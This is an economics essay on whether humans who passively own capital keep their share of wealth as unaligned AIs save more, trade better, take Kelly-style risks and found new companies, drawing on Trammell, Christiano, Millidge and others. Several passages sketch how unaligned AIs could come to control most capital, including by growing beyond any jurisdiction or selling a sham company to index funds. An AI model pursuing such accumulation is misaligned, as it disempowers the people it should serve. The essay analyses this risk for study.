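| Fraction of wealth traded each year | Lose 1% of each dollar traded | Lose 5% | Lose 15% |
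|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 94.2% | 85.2% |
| 5.3%, as for US shares | 93.9% | 76.0% | 44.7% |
| 20%, as for bonds | 81.1% | 36.4% | 4.9% |

As with badly chosen stocks, humans' small losses matter because their rivals start with so little. Suppose humans own $99 for every $1 their rivals own. If humans trade 5.3 percent of their holdings each year and lose 1 percent on each trade, they lose about five cents a year to their rivals, which adds about 5 percentage points to the rivals' return.

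The best-known model of informed trading implies that smarter rivals might push humans away from the right-hand side of the table. The model comes from Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 paper, *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. In it, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's payoff is unknowable in advance, but a trader who pays a cost c can learn the rest. Informed traders buy when the asset is too cheap, which raises its price and reveals some of what they know. Uninformed traders can learn from the price, but only imperfectly, because random changes in supply also move it.

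If prices revealed everything, nobody would pay for information, since anyone could read it from the price for free. But if nobody paid, prices would reveal nothing and it would be worth paying again. The market settles between these extremes, with prices just inaccurate enough to reward informed traders for their costs. When some traders pay and others don't, the fraction of the knowable variation in payoffs that prices fail to reveal is

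(e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the knowable part of the payoff's variance divided by the unknowable part. Suppose the numerator is 0.1. If n is 1, prices leave out 10 percent of what traders could know. If better AI raises n to 10, they leave out only 1 percent. Cheaper information lowers c, which also makes prices more accurate. The teacher can then buy at close to the right price without knowing anything, because thousands of competing AIs have already done the research. But Grossman and Stiglitz expect such markets to be thin, since traders who agree about nearly everything have little reason to trade.

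All this depends on anyone being free to become informed. If only one AI can learn what an asset is worth, and it trades on a small scale, others can learn almost nothing from the price, and the AI's advantage grows with the quality of its information. Better AI then makes the teacher's position worse. Trammell expects that investors with equal budgets will eventually get equally good AI advice, but allows that some may profit early on from private knowledge built up over a long time. The early years may also bring the most new companies, so passive owners could face their largest losses per trade when they have to trade the most.

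Index funds are also more exposed than the uninformed traders in the model, who at least consider what a price implies before they buy. A fund with a rule to own 99 percent of everything must buy at any price. According to Pedersen, if all investors behaved like this, anybody could sell shares in any company at whatever price they liked. New listings would boom, followed by bankruptcies and a collapse that left even good companies unable to raise money. In such a market, an AI could exploit human funds without outsmarting them, by creating an empty company, declaring it worth a billion dollars and selling them 99 percent of it. Some investors therefore have to be willing to refuse a price, and humans could have an aligned AI do this for them.

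The damage can be substantial even without fraud. Pedersen gives an example, meant only as an illustration, in which half of all companies are in an index and passive investors own 40 percent of the shares in those companies. Their buying makes companies in the index 12 percent more expensive than others, and active investors earn 0.49 percentage points a year more than passive ones before fees. If passive investors owned 99 percent of the shares, the same equations would give a gap of about 1.5 points. A broader index could be a remedy, since passive investors lose less the closer they get to holding everything. Covering 80 percent of companies instead of half reduces the original gap to 0.22 points.

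### Operators and assets that competition can't reach

Competition between operators works only if there are enough of them. Suppose one AI can earn 30 percent on capital, every other operator can earn 20 percent, and nobody can copy the best one. Owners compete for its services, so it can offer them 20.1 percent and keep the remaining 9.9. All owners who hire operators still earn about the same return, roughly 20 percent, but the best operator's own wealth grows much faster. Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, calls this a well-known concern about AI. Like any agent, an AI that uses real resources has to be paid, and under some market and property arrangements AIs could save their pay until they collectively control most capital.

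A monopoly need not hurt passive owners who can buy its shares. If the law prevents anyone from building a second port, the existing port may earn 40 percent on its equipment forever, because new capital can't come in and lower that return. But investors will bid up the port's shares until a new buyer earns the ordinary return, and someone who already owned 1 percent of everything keeps 1 percent of the monopoly. The danger is a monopoly whose shares a passive owner could never buy. Pedersen points out that nobody can be a passive investor in private companies, because nobody can demand to join every private deal on the same terms as the other investors.

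Some capital may be worth much more to its present owner than to anyone else. An AI might design a factory that it alone understands, which earns 30 percent when the AI runs it and 5 percent when anyone else does. If outsiders could buy the factory but not hire the AI, they would offer a price based on the 5 percent. The AI will not sell at that price, so it keeps the factory and the extra return. Investors usually bid up the price of a good company until it pays a normal return, but here that bidding never starts.

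Growth outside any market would be the hardest case. Trammell suggests that new technology may let large amounts of capital operate in international waters and outer space, beyond any country's jurisdiction. Suppose an unaligned AI there starts with a thousandth of the world's wealth, sells no shares, and grows at 20 percent a year while everyone else earns 10 percent. After about 79 years, it has more wealth than everyone else combined. Human funds could own 99 percent of everything for sale throughout that time and still end up with less than half of all wealth. The compounding gap in Christiano's Arbital essay applies here in full, because no one else can buy a share of the faster-growing capital.

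Such an AI would still have a reason to borrow from human investors. If it can earn 20 percent on additional capital, it gains by borrowing at 11 percent. Several AIs in the same position would bid against each other for loans, pushing the return to lenders toward 20 percent. But investors would lend only if they believed the AI would repay them even though no court could force it to.

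## Why equal returns do not guarantee equal shares

Suppose the retired teacher and an unaligned AI hold the same index fund, and both earn 5 percent a year. She spends part of her return on rent, food and trips to see her grandchildren. The AI reinvests everything so that it can influence the distant future. Each year, its holding grows a little relative to hers, even though they earn the same return.

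### The spending gap

Let every owner earn a return r. Humans spend a fraction c of their wealth each year and their rivals spend c − d, where d is the spending gap. Human wealth then grows at r − c and rival wealth at r − c + d, so the odds shrink as they do under an alignment tax, with d in place of τ:

s(t)/(1 − s(t)) = [s(0)/(1 − s(0))] × e^(−dt)

If humans start with 99 times as much capital as the other owners, and the others' capital grows three percentage points faster per year, the two shares become equal after ln(99)/0.03 years, or about 153. Humans would still hold 90 percent after 80 years, but only 10 percent after 226.

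Spending here means using up resources on things that earn nothing later. An AI's electricity and repairs don't count, because they are costs of earning the return. Some AIs might spend heavily, for example to run a favorite computation today, which uses up wealth just as a person's holiday does. But AIs with different goals will save at different rates, and the thriftiest will gradually come to own most of the wealth held by AIs. Even if the average AI starts out as extravagant as the average human, AIs as a group are likely to end up spending a smaller share of their wealth than humans do.

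### The most patient household

Economists have studied this problem among humans for a century. Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving by conjecturing that society would divide into a thrifty class living in bliss and an improvident one living at subsistence. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this conjecture in which the most patient household ends up with all the capital.

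In Becker's model, each household has a discount rate, which measures how much less it cares about next year than about this one. Suppose the teacher's is 5 percent and a more patient neighbor's is 2 percent. While capital earns more than 5 percent, both of them save. Their saving adds to the stock of capital, and because each extra machine is less useful than the last, that return falls. Once it drops below 5 percent, the teacher stops saving and starts to spend her wealth. The neighbor keeps saving until the return reaches 2 percent. By then the neighbor owns everything and the teacher lives on her wages.

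Becker proved this only for a steady state, in which nothing changes from year to year. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove that an economy reaches a steady state when time runs continuously, and that the less patient households own no capital after some finite date. But in models where time moves in steps, economists have found equilibria that cycle or behave chaotically, and one where less patient households never permanently lose their capital.

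Several of the model's conditions would be different in an economy run by AI:

- **Wages.** Less patient households live on their wages after they lose their capital. If machines replace human labor, there may be no wages to live on.
- **Borrowing.** Becker's households can't borrow. If they could borrow against all their future wages, they would do even worse. As Mitra and Sorger note, Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that less patient households would then eventually consume nothing.
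- **Diminishing returns.** If machines can replace labor, the interest rate may stay at 20 percent however much capital there is. The teacher would then keep saving and get richer forever, but her share would still shrink toward zero because her neighbor saves more. Takashi Hayashi describes a similar split at a constant interest rate, where some households' wealth grows without limit and that of others dwindles.
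- **Constant patience.** The result can fail if households become less patient as they get richer, because the leader then slows down. This may be true of people, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of an AI with a fixed goal.

The outcome also depends on how patience varies among humans. Suppose that a tenth of human wealth, $9.90 of the $99, belongs to people who save as much as the AIs do, and that everyone else spends three percentage points more. The spenders' share shrinks toward zero, but the savers still own 9.9 times as much as the AIs, so the human share settles at about 91 percent. A few patient people could therefore preserve most of the human share, though they would eventually own nearly all of it.

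### When the disadvantage happens only once

Christiano acknowledges that humans care about more than long-term influence, but argues that this may give AI only a one-time advantage, after which the two sides compete as before. In his example, an AI that starts with 1 percent of the world's resources might end up with 10 percent of the long-run influence. This would happen if, for instance, humans set aside $90 of their $99 to enjoy and invested the other $9 as single-mindedly as the AI invested its $1.

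The argument works if humans set aside a fixed part of their initial wealth for consumption and invest the rest, but not if they spend a fixed fraction of their wealth every year. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year, the AIs spend nothing, and humans begin by spending $2.97 a year, which is 3 percent of their $99. If their spending then grows at a rate g, they have to set aside $2.97/(0.20 − g) today to pay for all of it.

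| Yearly growth in human spending | Set aside today | Left to invest | Human share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $14.85 | $84.15 | 98.8% |
| 10% | $29.70 | $69.30 | 98.6% |
| 15% | $59.40 | $39.60 | 97.5% |
| 17% (always 3% of wealth) | $99.00 | Nothing | 0% |

People who always spend 3 percent of their wealth are, in effect, setting aside the whole fortune for consumption. They could avoid this by giving up little. If their spending grows by 15 percent a year, doubling about every four and a half years, they keep nearly all of their share. If it grows by 17 percent a year, doubling about every four years, their share eventually disappears.

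This kind of restraint is easier when returns are high. At a return of 5 percent, humans would have to set aside $59.40 even if their spending never grew, four times as much as at 20 percent.

Wei Dai called the one-time-advantage argument "too glib" because people might decide, after more thought, that they should have cared much more about the long run. In that case, even a single loss of influence could lose them much of the future's potential value. Christiano agreed that this was a real concern, and was particularly worried about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. In the formula, such gifts are worse than spending because they increase the rivals' wealth as well as reducing humans'.

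Christiano also suggests that a majority could take back the advantage by taxing savers. A yearly tax of 3 percent on the AIs' wealth would cancel a three-point gap. Humans would need to pass it while they still had the power. They would also have to exempt human savers, because a tax on everyone who saves would fall on the patient tenth of humans who are keeping the human share up.

### Risk and the Kelly rule

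Shares can also move because some owners take more risk than others. In the 20 percent economy, suppose AIs with $1 of their own borrow another dollar at 17 percent from humans who want a safe income. In an average year, the AIs earn 40 cents on $2 of capital and pay 17 cents in interest, so they make 23 percent on their own money. The human return falls only from 20 percent to 19.97 percent. In a bad year, the AIs lose twice as much on their capital as they would have without the loan, and they still owe the interest.

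The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a repeated bet that wins with probability p and pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the rule is to stake a fraction

f = p − (1 − p)/b

of one's wealth each time. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, then b is 1 and the fraction is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 percent. The table shows what happens to $100 after 100 tosses if heads comes up exactly 60 times.

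| Fraction staked on each toss | Expected gain per toss | $100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | $78 |
| 100% | 20% | Nothing |

Staking 40 percent doubles the expected gain, but the gambler usually loses money. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6, so one of each leaves her with 84 percent of what she had. Her average result is still about $220,000, because a few lucky runs end in enormous fortunes. The Kelly rule avoids the problem by maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, which determines growth when gains and losses multiply.

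Trammell applies this to the question of who will eventually own the world's wealth. Suppose everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, and at least some people invest roughly as Kelly recommends. Then, leaving aside some technicalities, the probability that those people own at least 99 percent of all wealth, or any other fraction short of the whole, approaches one over time. If saving rates differ, patience matters too. Trammell expects the world's wealth to go to those who start out richest, save the most, follow Kelly's approach most closely, and are best able to commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this strategy.

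An AI that cares about its share of the distant future has strong reason to follow the Kelly rule. Most people don't follow it, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who would be miserable if she lost half her savings may sensibly accept slower growth in exchange for less volatility.

### Which investors survive in a market

The odds in a market depend on what all the investors believe, whereas a gambler faces odds that somebody else has set. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) works through a simple case. Each year either A or B happens. Investors can buy a security that pays a dollar if A happens and another that pays a dollar if B happens. All investors save the same fraction of their wealth and divide their savings between the two securities according to how likely they think each event is. The price of each security is then the average of the investors'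 beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose the true chance of A is 60 percent. AIs know this, but humans think it is 50 percent. The AIs' wealth relative to the humans' grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when A happens and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 when B happens. These are the same numbers as for the Kelly bettor with the biased coin, because humans own 99 percent of the market and so offer the AIs nearly even odds. The AIs gain about 2 percent a year on average relative to the humans, and typically reach parity after about 228 years. As the AIs get richer, the price of A moves from about 50 cents toward 60, so it becomes more accurate even though the humans never change their beliefs.

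Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

The discount factor β measures patience, and is close to one for an investor who cares almost as much about next year as about this one. The second term measures how far her beliefs q are from the true probabilities p, summed across all possible outcomes. It is about 0.02 for the humans in the example, so their mistaken beliefs cost them as much as spending an extra 2% of their wealth each year. If an investor's index is lower than someone else's, her consumption eventually shrinks toward zero.

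Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that when an economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds and are allocated efficiently, so that nobody can gain without someone else losing, only patience and beliefs determine which investors survive. Complete markets, where investors can trade on every possible event, allocate resources this way. Investors' attitudes to risk don't affect survival in these economies. This is consistent with the Kelly rule, because Kelly investors win among people who all save the same fraction, while people in Blume and Easley's model also choose how much to save. More cautious investors may save enough to make up for their caution.

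*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) describes an earlier result by the same pair, in which the investors who make the most accurate predictions need not end up richest if everyone saves the same fraction and nobody follows the log-maximizing rule. Sandroni's own model lets investors choose how much to save. If they are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive.

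These theorems are less reliable when markets are incomplete, as all real markets are. Blume and Easley describe cases in which irrational optimists bid up the price of an asset so far that sensible investors see little point in saving. They spend their money instead and eventually disappear from the market, while the optimists survive. Coury and Sciubba find that investors with a range of beliefs can survive in incomplete markets, including some whose beliefs never approach the truth. Humans who understood the economy less well than AIs might therefore keep a lasting share, but it would be unwise to count on it.

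Economic growth is a bigger problem because, as Blume and Easley show, when total resources can grow without limit, survival also depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as its owner gets richer. Suppose a human and an AI both discount the future at 2 percent a year. If each became twice as rich, an extra dollar would be worth half as much as before to the AI and a quarter as much to the human. At a steady return r, each does best by spending a fraction r − (r − 0.02)/γ of its wealth every year, where γ is 1 for the AI and 2 for the human.

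At a 5 percent return, the AI spends 2 percent of its wealth each year and the human spends 3.5 percent, so an AI that starts with 1 percent of their combined wealth takes about 306 years to reach parity. At a 20 percent return, the AI still spends 2 percent but the human spends 11 percent, and parity takes only 51 years. The human's higher spending is reasonable because she expects to be so rich in twenty years that extra savings would benefit her little. A boom caused by AI could therefore widen the spending gap even between equally patient owners.

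Evidence about today's rich is more encouraging. Trammell notes that people with higher incomes save more, all the way up the income distribution. But this compares people within the same economy, so we can't infer from it what everyone would do if they all got rich together.

### How an owner of the whole market fares

*Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues, 2002) compares investment strategies in a model with incomplete markets, where investors reinvest all their wealth each period in assets that last one period. One strategy, a version of the Kelly rule, divides money between assets in proportion to each asset's expected share of the total payout. An investor who follows it ends up with the whole market, unless the strategy comes to coincide with holding the market. An investor who holds the market owns the same fraction of every asset,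 so their share of the market stays constant and they can neither take over nor be driven out.

If humans passively own 99 percent of every asset, Kelly-style AIs can only take over the remaining 1 percent. Trammell's prediction still holds, because the passive owners come to count as Kelly investors too. As the Kelly-style AIs drive out the other active investors, prices come to reflect the AIs' beliefs. Anyone who holds the market divides her money according to those prices, so she ends up with the same portfolio as the AIs.

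The result applies only to investors who hold the whole market portfolio. Someone who keeps half her savings in bonds does not hold that portfolio, so her share can shrink. The result also doesn't address the spending gap, because investors in Amir and colleagues' model consume nothing.

### Closing the gap

A simple remedy is for humans to agree on a rule that their spending will grow a few percentage points more slowly than the return on their capital. At a 20 percent return, their living standards would rise only slightly more slowly. But an individual who breaks the rule enjoys all of her extra spending, while her effect on the human share is too small to notice. Her heirs may break it too. Trammell warns that in a fully automated economy, a family that squandered its fortune could almost never recover, because it would have no wages to start again with.

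People can enforce the rule by leaving money to descendants in trusts that prevent them from spending it quickly. Trammell expects people to use trusts more as automation makes mistakes more damaging. The fee tail, an older device, similarly kept land within a family until most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago. Future governments might object to perpetual trusts for the same reasons, especially once the trusts owned most of the economy.

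Charitable foundations can also last a long time, but American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. Trammell argues that this minimum would matter very little if interest rates were many times higher, and that foundations can largely get around it anyway. The first point is true of a foundation's absolute wealth, but not of its share. If a foundation pays out 5 percent a year and a rival with the same returns spends nothing, the foundation's 99-to-1 lead would disappear in 92 years, whether they both earn 6 percent or 60. Humans who wanted to preserve their share through foundations would need to change the law or keep using the loopholes.

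Any binding commitment also makes it harder to respond when circumstances change. *Commitment vs Flexibility* models a person who is tempted to spend too much now, but who sometimes has a good reason to spend more. Only she knows how much she needs the money, so a trustee can't verify her reasons and release it only for real needs. A strict rule will sometimes leave her without money in an emergency, while a lenient one lets her give in to temptation. Humanity would face this problem on a larger scale, since a trust that couldn't spend its money during a war or a pandemic would preserve the human share of wealth but give up the flexibility that made the wealth worth having. AIs may have an advantage here as well, since Trammell notes that they may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy.

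Governments could narrow the gap by setting both a maximum and a minimum spending rate. Trammell suggests a maximum to stop people permanently running down the assets that they and their heirs will live on. A minimum, like the one for foundations, would prevent the wealth of the highest savers from outgrowing everyone else's. If it applied to AIs, it could close the gap without asking humans to save more. Trammell admits that the minimum would amount to a rather clumsy 100 percent tax on saving above some level, and that people might meet it by "spending" on things like research that are really investments. This would be even harder to police with AIs. If an AI bought a billion dollars' worth of computer chips and called the purchase consumption, a tax inspector would have to work out whether it was really an investment.

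## How new companies dilute the owners of existing ones

An owner's share of the world's wealth can shrink even if she saves every dollar she earns. A retired teacher's fund may hold a slice of every company on the market, but some of the most valuable companies of the 2050s don't exist yet, and their founders will own them at the start. Sharpe's arithmetic doesn't rule out this dilution, because it applies to a fixed set of assets and each new company adds to the set.

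New companies can reduce an existing owner's stake in the market in two ways that people often confuse. An owner who doesn't buy the new companies' shares will own less of the market, but she could have bought them at a fair price and lost nothing. She has a harder problem if the founders get rich without putting any money in, because her stake then falls even if she buys everything that is for sale.

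### Buying in and being diluted

Suppose all the companies on the market are worth $100 and pay $5 in dividends. A new shipping line raises $5 from investors and spends it on ships, so the market is now worth $105. The teacher owns 1 percent of everything and has received 5 cents. If she invests it in the shipping line, her holdings are worth $1.05, which is still 1 percent of the market. If she spends it on a bus fare, her holdings are worth $1, or 0.95 percent. Her share falls in the second case because she spent more than the people who bought the ships, not because anyone took anything from her. This is another example of the spending gap.

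Now suppose the founder has discovered a route that nobody else thought of, so $4 worth of ships makes a company worth $5. Investors pay a fair price of $4 for 80 percent of the company. The founder keeps the other 20 percent, worth $1, without paying for it. If the teacher reinvests all 4 cents of her dividends, she has $1.04 out of $105, or 0.99 percent. She hasn't spent anything or overpaid, but her share has fallen by about a hundredth. This is founder dilution, the fall in existing owners' share of total wealth when founders and insiders receive value in new firms without paying for it.

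Let new companies worth a fraction n of the market appear each year, and let insiders keep a fraction k of that value unpaid. If everyone reinvests, the existing owners' share shrinks by about nk a year:

share after t years ≈ starting share × e^(−nkt)

If n is 5 percent and k is 20 percent, the share shrinks by 1 percent a year. Passive owners have half of their original share after 69 years and 37 percent after a century. The table gives the fraction they keep after 100 years for other values of n and k.

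| New companies each year, as a fraction of the market | Insiders keep 10% | Insiders keep 20% | Insiders keep 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 5% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 20% | 14% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

Existing owners may still be getting richer while their share shrinks. But if the new shipping line merely takes customers from older ones, the founder's $1 comes out of the older companies' value, and existing owners have $99 out of $100. If the line had instead created $1 of new value, they would have $100 out of $101. Their share is almost the same in both cases, but in the first they are also $1 poorer than before.

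### The two percent dilution

The best-known figure for dilution comes from *Earnings Growth* (2003), by the investment managers William Bernstein and Robert Arnott. They argued that profits per share must grow more slowly than the economy, because much of the economy's growth comes from new companies and newly issued shares. Many investors in the 1990s had expected profits per share to grow faster than the economy.

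"Earnings Growth: The Two Percent Dilution" measures dilution in two ways. The first compares growth in dividends per share with growth in the whole economy across 16 countries from 1900 to 2000. Dividends per share grew more slowly than the economy by 2.3 percentage points a year in the seven countries that escaped serious destruction, and by 4.1 points in the nine that war devastated. The second compares the total value of the American stock market with the price of its shares. The ratio of total value to share prices rose 5.49-fold between 1926 and 2001, which implies that net issues of new shares averaged 2.3 percent a year.

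Existing shareholders could have participated in this growth by using their dividends to buy new shares. Bernstein and Arnott write that shareholders "did not (could not)" participate, but that is true only of the shares they already held. For most of the period, American shares paid yearly dividends of 4 or 5 percent of their price. An owner could have bought her part of the new shares with about half of her dividends and spent the rest.

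Their table shows how much difference reinvestment makes. American shares returned 6.7 percent a year after inflation, including dividends, while the economy grew by 3.3 percent. Over a century, an owner who reinvested all dividends would have multiplied her wealth by about 650, before taxes and fees, while the economy grew 26-fold. Returns exceeded economic growth in 14 of the 16 countries, matched it in Japan, and fell short by 0.1 percentage points in Italy.

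The two percent dilution therefore measures roughly how many new shares an owner had to buy to keep her share of the market. It counts both shares that investors paid for and shares that insiders got for nothing, so it isn't an estimate of founder dilution. If all the new shares had gone to insiders for nothing, a passive owner would have kept only 10 percent of her original share after a century. If a fifth of them had, she would have kept 63 percent. The figure also counts old family businesses that sold shares to the public for the first time, which added to the stock market without adding to the world's wealth. High returns don't rule out founder dilution either, since the founders' wealth may have grown even faster.

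Bernstein and Arnott also warn that rapid technological change could hurt shareholders in peaceful countries the way war hurt shareholders elsewhere, because an obsolete machine is worth as little as a bombed one. Whoever pays for the replacement will own it. Their warning applies well to AI.

### Ideas that nobody can buy in advance

The teacher would be safe from founder dilution if she could buy a small part of every future founder's ideas today, but she can't. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) modeled an economy of overlapping generations in which innovation reduces the profits of existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Older people would like to insure themselves by owning part of whatever the next generation invents, but some of those inventors are still at school and others haven't been born. The economists call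 this danger displacement risk. They estimated its size by comparing how much households from different generations consume, and found support for the model.

*Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) extended this to winners and losers within a generation, where it found most of the inequality in income, wealth and consumption. In its model, people sell ideas for new projects to companies, and the inventor and the company bargain over what the project is worth beyond the cost of building it. "Inventor" here means everyone who gains from new projects except the owners of publicly traded securities, including founders, skilled employees, venture capitalists and executives.

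The economists looked for the division of net value, along with the model's other unknowns, that would make a simulated economy best match 24 facts about consumption, investment and share prices. They estimated that inventors get 77 percent of net value. By the model's estimate of building costs, a project worth $1 costs about 45 cents to build. Inventors then receive 42 cents and shareholders make a profit of 13 cents, so k is about 42 percent. If new projects were worth 5 percent of the market each year, passive owners would keep about 12 percent of their original share after a century.

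This estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Its standard error is 39 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost any division between inventors and shareholders. It also depends mainly on average share returns, which are hard to measure because share prices are so volatile.

There is better evidence that displacement happens at all. Kogan and colleagues valued each patent by how much the share price of the company receiving it moved when it was granted. When other companies in an industry produced more valuable patents, companies with low share prices relative to their assets tended to earn lower profits over the following years. The decline was smaller for companies with high share prices relative to their assets. The stock market as a whole also tended to do badly in years when the value of new patents rose, though this relationship almost vanished over three-year periods.

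Inventors can't sell their future ideas because nobody can make them keep the bargain. A programmer could promise investors a fifth of everything she ever invents, but they couldn't force her to think, or stop her from resigning and saying she had her best idea afterwards. An employee who can leave also has a strong position when bargaining over an idea she has already had. In one survey that Kogan and colleagues cite, 71 percent of the founders of fast-growing American companies said they had copied or adapted an idea from a previous job.

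In the model, the kind of technology that arrives also matters to passive owners. Some inventions raise the value of existing companies by making their equipment more productive, as when an airline gets better scheduling software for the planes it already has. Others work only in new equipment, which competes with the old. In the model, these lower the total value of financial assets at first, even though the economy later produces more. An AI that could run today's factories would thus be much better for the teacher than one that needed completely different ones.

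### AI shares as insurance

Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, applied displacement risk to AI in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote from his outline. In the paper's model, investors can buy shares in listed AI companies but not founders' stakes or companies that have yet to list. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, a sudden and dramatic improvement in AI. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves ordinary households' share of it, so they consume a quarter less than before.

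In a singularity, the dividends of listed AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by a fifth. AI shares therefore pay out most when households need the money, which makes them a form of insurance. Investors pay more for shares that offer this insurance. If a singularity has a 1 percent chance each year and no chance of causing extinction, they pay about $26.50 for each dollar of yearly dividends from AI companies and $13.30 for each dollar from other companies.

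We can't use the model to estimate how much the founders of new companies would dilute a passive owner. It assumes that households lose half their share whatever they own, mainly because they lose income from work. In the model, listed companies' dividends also add up to all consumption, so a person who owned 1 percent of every listed company would keep receiving 1 percent of the total. The paper is more useful for explaining why owners might pay a high price for AI shares and still feel underinsured.

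Chen also considers government transfers in a more extreme example, where total consumption grows tenfold but households' share falls from 70 percent to 3.5 percent, so their consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on AI owners would raise households' consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. Households would be much richer than before the singularity but would receive only about a quarter of what the economy produced.

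### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main evidence that owning capital won't protect humans is the decline of landowning aristocrats after the Industrial Revolution began. At its start, they held most of the capital and controlled politics. Industry needed huge investments in factories, railways and canals, so they seemed well placed to own the new economy. Yet over one or two centuries they became at best a minor force, even in countries where no revolution overthrew them. David Duvenaud, a coauthor of the paper that Davidson's notes discuss, made the same comparison in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, adding that the aristocrats could see what was happening and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but somehow still missed out.

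Part of Millidge's explanation is that the new wealth took forms the aristocrats didn't own. A factory was riskier than a field, but it could earn far more, and its owner could build another one. AI may likewise create new kinds of capital, some hard to imagine today and others we can already guess at, such as computing power and digital minds.

Diversifying would help, but Millidge points out that even today no fund holds every startup in Silicon Valley. Limited access to private deals is part of the reason, but some founders also hardly need investors. Many industrialists took out a small loan, bought one factory or mine, and used its profits to buy the next. Successful websites also needed little outside money. If a founder can grow a company without selling shares, k is close to one, and the teacher can't buy in at any price.

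Millidge then argues that if even 1 percent of value goes to new entrants in each round of growth, the original owners' share declines geometrically, and after a few "economic generations" they own almost nothing. Their share would decline, but much more slowly than that. Suppose the economy doubles and entrants get 1 percent of the new wealth. Half of all wealth is old, so the original owners' share falls by only half a percent. At that rate, it would take about 138 doublings to halve their share. Bernstein and Arnott put the growth of the American economy between 1800 and 2000 at about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings.

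| Part of new wealth that goes to entrants | Original owners' share after 10 doublings, starting from 100% | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.3% |

The argument therefore depends on how much new value existing owners capture. Millidge guesses that they probably capture less than half of it today, which would ruin them within a few generations. But Millidge may be counting the full value of new companies, including the part that outside investors paid for. Bernstein and Arnott attribute more than half of economic growth to new ideas and new enterprises, and founders keep only some of that. Millidge is right that fast growth makes the problem more urgent, because ten doublings could take ten years instead of two centuries.

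The aristocrats are also a poor test of passive ownership because they held mostly one kind of asset. If they owned all the land in a country, worth half of its wealth, and land doubled in value while everything else grew twentyfold, their share would fall from 50 percent to 9 percent, even if founders kept nothing. Had they first exchanged half of their land for half of everything else, they would have kept their 50 percent, apart from founder dilution. They also lived on their rents, which probably reduced their share further. We can therefore learn little from their decline about how quickly founders dilute a diversified owner who reinvests. It is better evidence that rich and well-connected people may fail to diversify when they most need to.

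Some readers of Millidge's post doubted that the aristocrats did badly. One said that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families who kept their position. Nobles once made up about 2 percent of Europe's population, and very few of their descendants live on rents from land. Both readers could be right, but neither claim measures the nobles' share of wealth. If an economy's output and total wealth both grow a thousandfold, a family that becomes a hundred times richer loses nine-tenths of its share.

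Another reader objected that aristocrats were individuals with different interests, and that some grew rich as industrialists. The objection matters for the comparison with AI because a group can keep its share if enough of the new founders belong to it.

### Who the founders are

In all of this history, the founders were human. When the teacher loses a dollar of her share to a human founder, that dollar still belongs to a human. The founder also dilutes whatever AIs already own, so humans' combined share rises slightly. Similarly, in the *Left Behind* model, each household has some chance of having a valuable idea, so innovation doesn't change the average household's expected share. It makes most households' shares shrink slowly while a few jump.

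The human share falls only when AIs are the founders, or when they keep the gains of companies that humans founded in name. Let a be the part of founders' gains that goes to unaligned AIs. The human share then moves toward 1 − a, and the distance left to go shrinks by about nk a year:

s(t) ≈ (1 − a) + [s(0) − (1 − a)] × e^(−nkt)

The table assumes that humans start with 99 percent of all wealth and that nk is 1 percent.

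| Part of founders' gains that goes to unaligned AIs | Human share after 100 years | Human share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 93% | 90% |
| 50% | 68% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 0% |

In the long run, then, humans' share of wealth depends on how much of the new wealth comes from companies they found, and hardly at all on how much they owned at the start. The total can also hide a large shift in wealth from other people to founders, which might matter to someone like the teacher. In the first row, people who never found a company go from owning 99 percent of all wealth to owning about 36 percent in a century, and founders and their heirs own nearly all the rest.

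A commenter replying to Millidge argues that aligned AI would solve the problem if it was competitive and nobody resorted to violence, because humans would no longer know less than their rivals and their AI agents would work faithfully for them. The commenter compares this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats owned some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching them. In the formula, too, humans' share of wealth doesn't change if they own 99 percent of it and receive 99 percent of founders' gains.

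But this reply assumes that there is no alignment tax, and passive ownership is supposed to work even if there is one. The teacher avoids the tax on operating companies by letting somebody else run hers, but that doesn't help her found new ones. The tax could also matter more for founding companies than for running them. An aligned AI that runs a factory 10 percent less well still earns most of the profit, but if it takes 10 percent longer to have an idea, another AI may already have started the company.

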